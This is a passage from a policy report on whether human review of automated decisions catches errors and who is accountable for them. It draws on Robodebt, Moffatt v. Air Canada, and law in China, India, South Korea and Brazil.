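Laboratory tasks differ from official work in ways that could make people look worse or better at review. Participants usually cannot phone an applicant or ask for another document, as a good caseworker would. They have no professional reputation at stake and little experience of the system. But they have no manager who resents delays, and they know that someone is studying them.

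Errors are also far more common in experiments than in practice. The chatbot in Pakistan was wrong in half the cases for one group of doctors. An officer whose software is wrong once in 200 cases may stop looking for mistakes long before one appears. And researchers choose cases with known answers, whereas a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

One study of officials at work was more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account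 and other records, independent information that many participants in experiments lack.

Field evidence from Asia, Africa and Latin America is scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across these regions in a decade. Latin American governments alone use at least 234 known algorithms. One of the few full audits covered Robot Laura, which predicts when Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate and had processed more than 8.6 million visits by 2021. The audit found gaps in how the predictions fitted into the hospitals' existing decision-making. A law can require a doctor or official to consider a system's output, but in most of these countries nobody has published evidence on whether they do.

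### Robodebt

In 2015, the Australian government began a scheme, known as Robodebt, that removed human checking from the calculation of welfare debts. The welfare department had long compared the income people reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, an officer would normally investigate and could ask an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, software sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software could divide her annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

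Averaging fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight. The software would conclude that she had failed to report A$500 for every fortnight on the benefit, and bill her for overpayment.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and in May 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the state had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

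In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It criticised the scheme for removing human involvement and shifting the burden of proof to benefit recipients, many of whom could not gather the evidence. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and that an independent body have the power to monitor such systems.

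Robodebt is strong evidence for checking the facts behind a decision, but weaker evidence for just requiring an official to sign it. The averaging rule had no proper legal basis, so an officer who applied it by hand would have raised the same unlawful debt. The old process protected people because officers could obtain pay records that showed when the money was earned. An officer with 72 seconds and only the annual figure would have had nothing to check it against.

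The scheme also shows that an appeal may change little beyond the case itself. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against these rulings but kept averaging other people's incomes for more than two years.

### Reasons and appeal

Even if reviewers do not improve accuracy on average, review can give someone the reasons for a decision and a chance to answer them. Under the ICO's draft, a lender would tell a rejected borrower which data it used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. She could then respond to the factor that counted against her, for example by explaining that she missed payments while in hospital.

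In most of the experiments, the reviewer and the software had the same facts, and the test was which of them judged those facts better. A borrower who objects adds a fact that the software never had. The reviewer does not need to predict repayment better than the model to see that a hospital stay explains a gap. The recheck in Telangana restored more than 15,000 claims in much the same way, by giving officials facts that were missing from the databases or mixed up in them. Green's third premise is therefore a weaker argument against review on request than against having an official approve every case, although it still applies if the reviewer ignores what the borrower sends.

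### Designs that help reviewers catch mistakes

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept much of Green's diagnosis but want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of merely adding a person. They warn against using a simple list of what people and machines each do better to divide work between them, because the result can combine human slowness and bias with machine inflexibility. The kind of rule they propose would cover the reviewer's workload, training and interface as well as the software.

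Small changes to the screen can affect how people use an AI's suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several with 199 online participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the suggestion at once with an explanation. They still followed some, and they liked the more demanding designs less. A bank could adopt the first design by hiding the score until the officer has recorded a provisional view, though that would take far longer than 72 seconds.

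The EDPS suggests that an organisation should presume decisions are automated when its staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is the police in Durham, England, where officers formally decided what to do with suspects but frequently followed a tool's prediction of reoffending. The presumption would stop an organisation from treating a person's presence as sufficient protection and encourage it to provide the other safeguards as well, though it would not make anyone a better reviewer.

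### What override rates can prove

An override rate is the share of the software's results that reviewers change. It is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because it doesn't show whether the changes were correct. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants and an officer overrides 50 refusals, a rate of 5 per cent. She may have found all 50 mistakes, or she may have found only ten and wrongly approved 40 people whom the software was right to refuse.

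A very low rate is just as ambiguous, because officers who read each case carefully and officers who sign automatically can leave the same record. The rate is informative only alongside an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. If an audit finds that 3 per cent of refusals are wrong and officers have changed none of 10,000 refusals, they have missed about 300 mistakes, and their review is ineffective however many training certificates they hold.

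The ICO's draft treats regular reversals after complaints as a possible sign of a problem with the software. But people who complain, like the families who applied for Telangana's recheck, are not a random sample. If a lender reverses 30 per cent of contested refusals, that does not show that 30 per cent of all its refusals were wrong. A low reversal rate may mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers defer to it.

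Guidance from Abu Dhabi Global Market recommends recording why reviewers accepted or rejected automated results and flagging reviewers who routinely agree. The recorded reasons are useful if they refer to something in the file, but an officer in a hurry can paste the same sentence into every case. Even good records may not establish automation bias in a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving it would often require knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows that.

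A more direct test is to plant mistakes. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A bank could slip invented applications with wrong scores into an officer's queue and count how many she catches. It could then send a random sample of real cases to a second officer who has not seen the scores. The planted cases would measure whether the first officer detects the kinds of error the bank thought to invent. The second officer might find other kinds if she has more than 72 seconds for each file.

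## Who is accountable when a human and a machine decide together

A bank can measure how many mistakes a loan officer misses by planting some in her queue. It still has to decide whether the officer, the bank or the company that built the model answers for the mistakes that affect real borrowers. Laws and company policies often make someone "accountable" without specifying what they owe, and the word can mean four different things.

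Answerability is a duty to give reasons for a decision. Responsibility for a task, such as testing a model for bias, is a duty to do it even if nobody complains. Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone for harm. A named contact is a person outsiders can reach.

Several parties can be accountable for a single loan refusal, each in a different sense. A call-centre worker reads out the reasons, a risk manager was responsible for testing the model, the bank pays any damages, and the privacy policy names a data-protection officer who does not know about the case. The table shows how four countries treat each sense of accountability for private companies.

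| | Who owes reasons | Who must check the system | Who pays for harm | Whose contact details are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The handler, for decisions of major influence | The handler | The handler, unless it proves that it was not at fault | A data-protection officer, if the handler has large volumes of data |
| India | Nobody, under the data protection Act | The largest data users, from May 2027 | Probably the company that uses the model, under general law | The lender's complaints contact |
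| South Korea | The controller, for solely automated decisions | Suppliers of high-impact AI | Left to other laws | The person supervising each high-impact system |
| Brazil | The controller, for solely automated decisions, subject to trade secrets | No specific duty until the AI bill passes | The company, often without proof of fault | A data-protection officer |

### Companies that blame the software

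China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed in 2021, holds platforms responsible for their algorithms' decisions and rejects the earlier argument that they should not be because algorithms are neutral technology, according to China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021). Article 24 requires those who handle personal data to keep results fair, even when an algorithm produced them. Article 54 also requires them to audit their use of the data regularly. In the publication's view, this lets regulators examine the algorithm itself as well as its effects.

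Those provisions assign tasks and require explanations. China Justice Observer's view was that the law left it unclear how platforms would pay for damage. Article 69 partly resolves this by requiring a handler that infringes someone's rights in her personal information and causes damage to pay unless it proves it was not at fault. This helps a borrower who can't see inside the bank's model, because the bank has to produce the evidence about fault. She must still show that the refusal infringed her rights in her data, which is difficult if the data were accurate and the only error was in how the model evaluated them.

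India has no statute on liability for AI. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *India's AI Governance Regime*, expects liability to follow control. Under the ordinary law of negligence, contract and consumer protection, the company that brought AI into a decision would be liable for it, and could not escape liability by blaming an opaque algorithm or an outside supplier. If a credit model discriminated because of biased training data, a court would ask whether the lender had taken reasonable steps to audit the model, keep a human in the loop and monitor the results.

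A lawyer predicts that courts will treat having a human in the loop as evidence that a lender took care. If they do, an officer who signs every refusal would help the lender's case even if she never catches a mistake, so a court would have to examine what she actually did.

India's financial rules make it easier to predict who will be held accountable. The securities regulator's 2025 amendment makes a regulated firm responsible for the AI tools it uses, including those it buys. The Reserve Bank's lending rules address models less directly, but their complaints procedure never directs borrowers to the vendor.

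Brazil relies on civil and consumer law while its AI bill is pending. Under Article 14 of the Consumer Defence Code, a company must compensate consumers for harm from a defective service even if it was not at fault, and the courts apply the Code to banks. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice held that credit scoring is lawful. It also held that the companies involved can be jointly liable, even if they were not at fault, when a lender wrongly refuses credit because of incorrect or outdated data (Special Appeal 1.419.697).

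A claim under Brazil's Consumer Code does not require software to have made the decision alone. If a Brazilian bank adds a human officer to its decision process, its decisions may fall outside the right to review in Article 20 of the data-protection law, but the Consumer Code still applies to the bank.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

None of these countries lets a company treat its software as the accountable party. In Canada, an airline came close to arguing that it could.

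Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but linked to a page where the airline said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply afterwards. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not refund the difference.

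In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

In the Air Canada case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", the phrase for which the case is best known. The argument would fail even if a chatbot were a separate entity, because human employees are separate legal persons too, and employers regularly pay for careless statements that their staff make at work.

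Older judgments reach the same result by treating software as its user's tool. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, cites a 1972 American case in which an insurer's computer renewed a policy. The court held the insurer to the renewal, reasoning that a computer operates only as its programmers direct. That reasoning fits a language model less well, since its developers do not write or foresee each answer. But a company can still be liable because it chose to put the software in front of customers and can test it, restrict it or switch it off, while the customer can do none of these.

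The Moffatt decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Sookman suggests that a better-prepared company might describe how it trained and tested its chatbot and argue that a wrong answer was not negligent. He adds that Air Canada's chatbot was reportedly not developed using AI.

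The Moffatt decision is well known but gives limited help to a rejected borrower. Moffatt won by proving reliance on a chatbot's false statement and a resulting loss. A borrower whom a model wrongly refuses has usually relied on no such statement, and her complaint is about the judgement itself. The decision is good authority that a company can't disown what its chatbot tells customers, but it does not establish that a company must compensate people whom its software misjudges.

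### South Korea's shared duties and named supervisors

South Korea's AI Basic Act mainly assigns tasks. When one company develops a high-impact system and a second uses it to provide a service, the second can rely on the developer's work on risks, explanations and user protection. Under Article 27 of the enforcement decree, reproduced in the science ministry's duty guideline, the second company can no longer rely on that work if it significantly changes the system's function, for example by using it for a markedly different purpose.

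Under the guideline, whether a change is significant depends on its effect on factors such as performance, safety, purpose, context and reliability. A lender that bought a model for car loans and used it for mortgages might therefore lose the benefit of the rule. A company that builds a general-purpose model into its own loan-screening system would certainly lose it, because the ministry regards such a company as a developer.

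In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen thinks the rule is less generous than it looks because, on his reading, the second company must build the developer's safeguards into its own procedures and add to them where its use creates new risks. That is sensible, since a developer can't know every lender's customers. However, the lender may have trouble checking the developer's work, because the decree only requires the developer to make an effort to cooperate when the lender asks for documents.

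The rule also determines only whether the second company has complied with the Act. A court hearing a damages claim could still find a lender careless for using a model it never examined.

Each company remains responsible for human supervision and must publish its supervisor's name and contact details at its premises or on its website. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* gives the purpose as "a clear line of accountability". The decree's wording guarantees only that outsiders can find the supervisor. It does not make the supervisor personally liable or require them to give reasons to a rejected applicant.

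Publishing the name of the person in charge of a particular system, as happens under the Korean rule, is more useful than publishing a data-protection officer's name, as Chinese and Brazilian companies may have to do. A data-protection officer usually deals with privacy across a whole company, while a journalist or regulator can ask the person in charge of a system what she did about a known fault. But publishing her name also exposes her to blame for faults she could not have prevented.

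### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the problem of a person with little control over an automated system taking the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Cooling water was draining out through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

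The first claim in this argument is that people tend to blame the nearest human because her mistake is visible, while a designer's or manager's decision may have been made years earlier. The second is that this blame protects the system from criticism and so leaves its faults in place. Three Mile Island supports the first claim better than the second. The presidential commission blamed the operators heavily, but one of its central recommendations was to pay more attention to how people and control systems interact.

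A few well-known accidents can't establish how often human operators are blamed when automated systems fail, or how much of that blame is undeserved. Elish begins with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Investigators criticised Uber's safety procedures, but they also found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she had some control and failed to use it.

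Pilots are a better comparison for named supervisors. Software flies a modern aircraft for most of its time in the air, but American regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) treats this as another moral crumple zone. However, the same regulations give the pilot in command final authority over the flight, and a pilot who thinks an aircraft is unsafe can refuse to take off. Holding someone responsible in this way is fair to the extent that they actually have such authority.

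The Korean rule only partly passes that test. The ministry's guideline asks for a supervisor with the power to intervene and recommends that whoever manages the system's risks be independent of the development team. But because the guideline is not binding, a company could comply with the rule by publishing the name of a junior engineer who can press the emergency stop but would be fired for using it without permission.

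One improvement would be to name an executive who controls the budget and the release schedule. This would be a small change for large companies, since the guideline's sample form already lists a chief risk officer as head of the committee that approves risk policy. Another would be to record each time a manager refused a change the supervisor had asked for. Applicants who only want to complain do not need a personal name. An address that someone has to answer would serve them as well without exposing an employee to abuse.

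### One refused loan in four countries

Suppose a fruit seller applies for a loan to buy her summer stock. The bank scores her with a model from an outside vendor. Her data are accurate, but the model underrates people with seasonal incomes and recommends refusal. An officer who has 72 seconds for each case agrees, and the seller loses a summer's profit.

In China the bank is accountable as the handler. She can probably make it explain the decision even though an officer signed, and it can't send her to the vendor instead. Compensation is much less certain because her data were correct. If she can still claim it, the bank has to prove that it was not at fault, and giving an officer 72 seconds per file would be poor evidence of care.

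In India she could sue as well as complain, and if Krishnamurthy is right about control, the bank could not blame the vendor. She would still have to persuade a court that the bank owed her a duty of care over a loan it was free to refuse. The bank might have a better claim against the vendor. If the vendor made accuracy central to its sales pitch, a court may interpret the contract's limits on liability in light of those promises.

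In Brazil, the borrower does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she must show that the service was defective. The 2014 ruling would help her more if the model had counted a debt she had already repaid. The bank and the company that kept the database could then both have to pay. If the data were accurate, she would have to argue that a model that misjudges a whole class of borrowers makes the service defective.

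South Korea is the hardest case because, on the ministry's narrow reading of the AI Basic Act, the bank may be only a "user" with no duty to supervise the model. The published name would then be that of the vendor's supervisor, who has never seen the fruit seller's file and can't change the bank's decision. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives some support to a wider reading. It gives the example of a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening services, and so has duties as both a developer and a deployer, though this company could be a vendor as easily as a lender.

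If the bank counts as an operator, it must name its own supervisor but can rely on the vendor's work for the three shared duties. The officer's signature may also hurt the borrower by weakening her right to an explanation under the Credit Information Act. That right covers evaluations made without the bank's employees, so the bank could argue that 72 seconds of an employee's involvement removes it.

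In all four countries, the fruit seller would normally pursue the bank rather than the officer. The officer's risk comes mostly from her employer, although Chinese regulators can fine individuals who are directly responsible for a breach. The bank's records will show that she approved the refusal. Unless they also show who set her target of 400 cases a day, an internal inquiry could easily conclude that the mistake was hers.

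## How far the rules are enforced

A rule that makes a bank accountable for wrongly refusing a loan does little for the applicant unless someone can enforce it. Enforcement has four steps: a person learns that software made or shaped the decision, she complains to the organisation, a regulator or a court, an authority or court acts, and the organisation changes how it treats other people too. The last step failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the department kept averaging incomes after tribunal members had ruled against it in individual cases.

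### Proving what the software did

Many Chinese shoppers suspect breaches of Article 24's rule on fair prices. *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (Wen and Zhu, 2024) cites a survey by Beijing's consumer association in which at least 80 per cent of respondents believed that a company had used their data to overcharge them. Yet consumers very rarely win such cases. Some respondents may have blamed an algorithm for an ordinary price change, but those who were right would have struggled to prove it.

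A shopper who is charged more than a friend can't see whether the gap came from her purchase history or from the time of the order. In a 2019 case in Changsha, before Article 24 existed, a platform showed that its delivery fees varied over time. The court decided that orders placed at different times were not comparable and that the customer had too little evidence of pricing based on personal data. Wen and Zhu want courts to shift the burden of proof, so that the platform would have to justify a price difference once the customer had shown that it existed and that the platform had collected her data.

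Some customers with good evidence never get a judgment because they settle. The lawyer Liu Xinyu told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that a platform expecting to lose may offer five or even ten plane tickets to someone overcharged for one, and that most people accept. A settlement leaves no judgment for other customers to cite, and the platform can keep its pricing.

A person may also have to approach the company before suing. Mayer Brown (2024) describes a Chinese case in which a customer could sue without first asking the company because he claimed that inadequate notice and consent had infringed his rights to know and decide. The court said that people claiming access or deletion, by contrast, must first ask the company and be able to show that they could not exercise the right. A request for an explanation under Article 24 resembles a request for access, so a borrower would be wise to make it in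 writing and keep the reply.

### A human recheck that failed in court

A user surnamed Tang posted a little over 200 characters of advice on a Chinese platform, including a suggestion to learn to drive during a quiet holiday. The platform's software classified the post as unlabelled AI writing. The platform hid it, barred Tang from posting for a day and rejected an appeal.

The Beijing Internet Court included the case in a collection of AI rulings published in September 2025. It accepted that the platform could check posts for AI writing, but held that the platform had to give a reasonable explanation of the result because it alone controlled the software. The court said users should normally offer some evidence, such as drafts, but recognised that there are no drafts of a spontaneous reply. The platform produced its algorithm's registration details, but the court could not connect them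 to the dispute.

The platform also relied on a human recheck. Its reviewers required a post to show very obvious human emotion, a standard the court found neither scientific nor persuasive. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

The court examined how the reviewers had reached their view, as a test of meaningful review requires, and did not simply accept that a person had looked. But it decided the case on Tang's contract with the platform, not on Article 24, so a count of Article 24 cases would omit it. A one-day ban might not have had the "major influence" that the article requires, so contract law may have given Tang a remedy that data-protection law would not.

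Judges also have little guidance on the article's third paragraph, which contains the rights to an explanation and to refuse. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, Liu and Zhao (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, call the paragraph's wording vague and say that courts lack a settled way to review explanations. They propose that judges check whether the decision had a major influence, whether the explanation was lawful and reasonable, and how much detail the setting required, before considering liability.

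Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that most Chinese lawsuits over personal information are public-interest cases rather than suits brought by individuals. Article 70 allows prosecutors and certain organisations to bring these cases when a breach affects many people. These cases help when each person has lost only a few yuan, but a borrower with an unusual complaint has to persuade a prosecutor or one of these organisations to take it up.

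### Suits against the Chinese state

Xixin Wang, a law professor at Peking University, reports that no citizen in China has sued the government over an automated administrative decision. A specialist's statement about the whole country is better evidence than a database search that finds nothing, but Wang may have missed cases, because Chinese courts do not publish every judgment and a motorist who contests a speed-camera fine may be challenging an automated decision without calling it one. Wang adds that nobody has systematically studied how much of China's administration is automated, so the number of unchallenged decisions is unknown.

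Officials can face punishment without a lawsuit, as in the Henan health-code scandal. The bank customers could see on their phones that their codes had turned red, and in June 2022 several complained online or to journalists. Disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, announced an investigation on a Friday and published their findings the following Wednesday.

China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that 1,317 customers received red codes, including 871 who were not in the province. Two officials at the city's epidemic control centre ordered this, and two other officials and a manager at a data company carried it out. One of the two who ordered it lost his Party and government posts, and the other received a serious warning and a demotion. The remaining three received demerits.

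These penalties were somewhat heavier than the demotions of a few low-ranking officials that Wang describes. But the authorities relied on Party rules, health-code regulations and the law on discipline for public officials, not on the Personal Information Protection Law. China Daily mentions no compensation for the depositors.

It is also doubtful that the misuse stopped. In early July, an official on Zhengzhou's government hotline said depositors had reported red codes again, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. Sixth Tone also reported that red codes were still appearing. The cause was not yet known and may have been a technical fault, but the depositors had no court order they could use to make the city explain.

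### Brazil's 230 judgments

Brazilian courts have discussed the right to review far more often. For *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais*, Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026) collected 24,634 court documents on data protection published between October 2024 and October 2025. With the help of AI tools, they selected 5,555 judgments that discussed the LGPD in substance and cited particular articles. Of these, 230 (about 4 per cent) concerned the right to review in Article 20, more than any other individual right. The right to correct data was second, with 144.

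The cases fall into three main groups. Drivers and couriers challenge the loss of their accounts, users of social networks and online marketplaces challenge suspensions, and consumers question their credit scores or entries on debt registers. In the 94 credit cases, judges often mentioned Article 20 but based their decisions on other rights, such as access, correction or deletion. The figure of 230 therefore overstates how many cases were decided on the right to review.

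The results are mixed, and Silva and colleagues give no overall success rate. Some judges held that a platform acted unlawfully when its software blocked a worker's account without offering a chance to respond or a human review, and they awarded damages and ordered the platform to reactivate the account. Others rejected claims because the workers had not proved that they first asked the platform for a review. A worker who goes straight to court can therefore lose for not requesting a review first, even though Article 20 does not expressly require this before suing.

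Some of these judges expected human review even though President Bolsonaro's veto had removed it from Article 20. They were deciding whether it was fair to cut off someone's income, often alongside labour law claims, and may not have considered the legislative history. The survey's sample includes no higher-court judgment on individual data rights, so the disagreement remains. But a platform that answers every request by rerunning its software now risks losing in some courts.

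In one case from Minas Gerais, a woman booked a rental car online and received a confirmation, but the company turned her away at the counter because of an "internal data analysis". When she asked for the reason, the company replied that the LGPD prevented it from telling her. The judge ruled that the law entitled her to information and a review, and awarded damages. She could sue because she had a written confirmation and was refused in person, evidence that a job applicant lacks when software leaves them off a shortlist without notice.

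The researchers checked the survey's AI tools on a random sample of 300 decisions and found the tools about 94 per cent accurate at identifying relevant decisions and the articles cited. The survey covers only publicly available judgments, so it cannot show how many people asked a company for a review and got one, or gave up when the company ignored them.

### Two British disputes over human checks

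In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 over its use of facial recognition, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The force scanned crowds for people on a watchlist, and officers looked at each match before acting on it. The force lost partly because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The officers' checks did not make up for this, since people also make mistakes in identifying faces. The court was applying equality law, not the right to human intervention, but the same reasoning would weaken a bank's claim that its model is fair because a loan officer signs off on the decisions.

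Uber Eats removed the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang after checks that compared his selfies with his profile photograph, and he brought a claim for racial discrimination. Uber said that its process included human review. The parties settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether that review was adequate.

### What regulators can impose

The maximum penalties vary enormously. The table covers the laws with the most direct bearing on automated decisions.

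| Law | Maximum penalty | Can the regulator use it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, for serious violations | Yes |
| China: algorithm recommendation rules | 100,000 yuan | Yes, if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the breach is serious |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Generally 3% of total revenue for serious violations; fixed fines for minor ones | Yes |
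| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 30 million won | Generally not until at least January 2027 |
| Brazil: LGPD | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation | Yes |
| United Kingdom: UK GDPR | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| Quebec: private-sector privacy act | C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, for administrative penalties | Yes |
| Kenya: Data Protection Act | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | Yes |
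| India: data protection Act | 1.5 billion rupees for failing to carry out algorithm checks | No, not before May 2027 |

A high maximum penalty deters a company only if the regulator uses it for this kind of breach. South Korea's privacy regulator imposes large penalties, but mainly for leaks. In August 2025 it ordered a telecommunications company to pay about 134.7 billion won (roughly US$90 million) after the data of more than 23 million users leaked. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists the regulator's main actions of 2024 and 2025, which concern leaks, transfers of data abroad and a foreign website's refusal to hand over documents. None concerns Article 37-2, though a list of main actions would leave out a warning or a small fine.

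Leaks of personal data are also easier for the regulator to find than breaches of the rules on automated decisions. A South Korean company must notify the people affected within 72 hours of discovering a leak and report larger leaks to the authorities, and these reports often lead to investigations. A company that rejects a job applicant by software does not have to report anything. The applicant could sue for damages, but only on her own, because the privacy law provides no class action for damages.

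Brazil's data authority has also had other priorities. It issued its first penalty under the LGPD to Telekall, over the sale of WhatsApp contact lists for election advertising and the company's failure to appoint a data-protection officer. Brazilian drivers can go to court without waiting for the authority, which helps explain why judges discussed Article 20 so often while the authority was still planning its rules.

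### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's science ministry is deferring investigations and fines under the AI Basic Act for at least the law's first year (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. The ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and says the delay will ease early implementation. It has opened a help desk where companies can ask how the Act applies to them.

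Min criticized the plan in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* when the ministry published its draft decree in September 2025. Min quoted ministry documents that described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min also called the maximum penalty of 30 million won (about US$20,000) nominal. The telecommunications penalty was almost 4,500 times as large. Min concluded that only the privacy law and its regulator had the power to deal with AI's harms.

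The ministry has a fair argument for delaying fines. It published its final guideline on which systems are high-impact on the day the Act took effect, so companies could hardly have complied with it in advance. The late guideline is a weaker reason to delay investigations, which the ministry could use, without punishing anyone, to check whether companies have appointed supervisors who can intervene.

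The end of the grace period may change less than either side expects. The Act imposes fines for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a ministry order. A company that neglects human supervision would therefore normally be fined only after the ministry had found the problem and ordered a correction, and the company had not complied. A US$20,000 fine would matter much less to a large lender than the publicity.

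Min also puts somewhat too much faith in the privacy law. The law has a strong regulator and large penalties, but little in the regulator's published priorities suggests that it will use those penalties for a rejected applicant. Refusing to reconsider one person's case would probably count as a minor violation with a fixed fine, not a serious one that could cost 3 per cent of revenue.

### China's algorithm campaigns

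Chinese regulators often try to change many platforms' behaviour at once. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration and three other departments ran a campaign against problems including manipulated rankings, price discrimination, and delivery deadlines that pushed riders to break traffic rules. Platforms inspected their own algorithms first, and local regulators then checked the results.

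A campaign can help a rider who has never heard of Article 24, and she does not have to prove how the algorithm works. However, she gets no finding about her own suspension and no ruling to rely on when the campaign ends. The campaign's effect is also hard to measure. Platforms have since agreed to stop some deductions for late deliveries, but labour negotiations and planned legislation may have influenced them as much as the campaign did.

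An earlier promise gives some reason for caution. In 2021, ten platforms signed a pledge not to use customers' data to overcharge them. Three years later, Wen and Zhu wrote that complaints still surfaced around the annual November sales. Some complaints were that platforms were keeping regular customers out of promotions, which a platform can do without breaking a promise about prices.

### What a lack of cases means

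If a country gives people a right to human review but has almost no cases, companies may be complying with the law, making few mistakes and correcting them when customers object. Alternatively, people may not know that software rejected them, may be unable to prove it, or may settle before a judge can rule.

Compliance must explain some of the lack of court cases. Most borrowers whom a bank accepts have nothing to complain about, and a mistake that a bank reverses within a week does not appear in court records. Lawsuits also tend to concern disputes that companies handled badly. Brazil may therefore have 230 judgments because its companies behave worse or its courts are easier to use, rather than because its law works better.

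But the existing cases suggest that many automated decisions go unchallenged because the people affected can't see them. The Brazilian drivers found their accounts blocked, the Henan depositors saw red codes, and the platform told Tang which rule the post had broken. South Korea's largest privacy penalty followed a leak, which companies must disclose. In contrast, rejected job applicants usually get a message that does not mention software. Hiring is not among the main subjects of the Brazilian Article 20 cases, although losing a job opportunity can matter as much as losing an account.

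This pattern does not prove that hidden mistakes are common. Rejected applicants may sue less often because they have no existing contract or income to lose, which makes damages harder to prove. Some disputes are public but classified under another law, as Tang's was under contract law and the Bridges case under equality law, so a search for cases that cite a right to human review would miss both.

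Companies hold most of the data needed to tell the explanations apart. A regulator would need to know how many consequential decisions software made alone, how many of the people affected were told, how many asked for a review, and how many reviews changed the result. It would also need the number of settlements and an independent check of a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged.

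Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 people in a year. Fifty ask for a review, and the lender reverses 20 refusals. If an audit estimates that the software wrongly refused 3,000 people, review has corrected fewer than 1 per cent of the mistakes, and the small number of requests is no sign of compliance. If the audit finds only about 30 mistakes, review has corrected about two-thirds of them, and the small number of requests is much more reassuring.

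New duties to notify people, such as Western Australia's, offer another test. If requests for human intervention rise after such a duty starts and many succeed, people had probably been missing mistakes because they didn't know about the software. If few succeed, the decisions may have been sound, or the reviewers may simply be agreeing with the software. To find out which, someone would have to recheck a sample of the rejected requests without seeing the software's answer.

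## China's and Singapore's rules for AI agents

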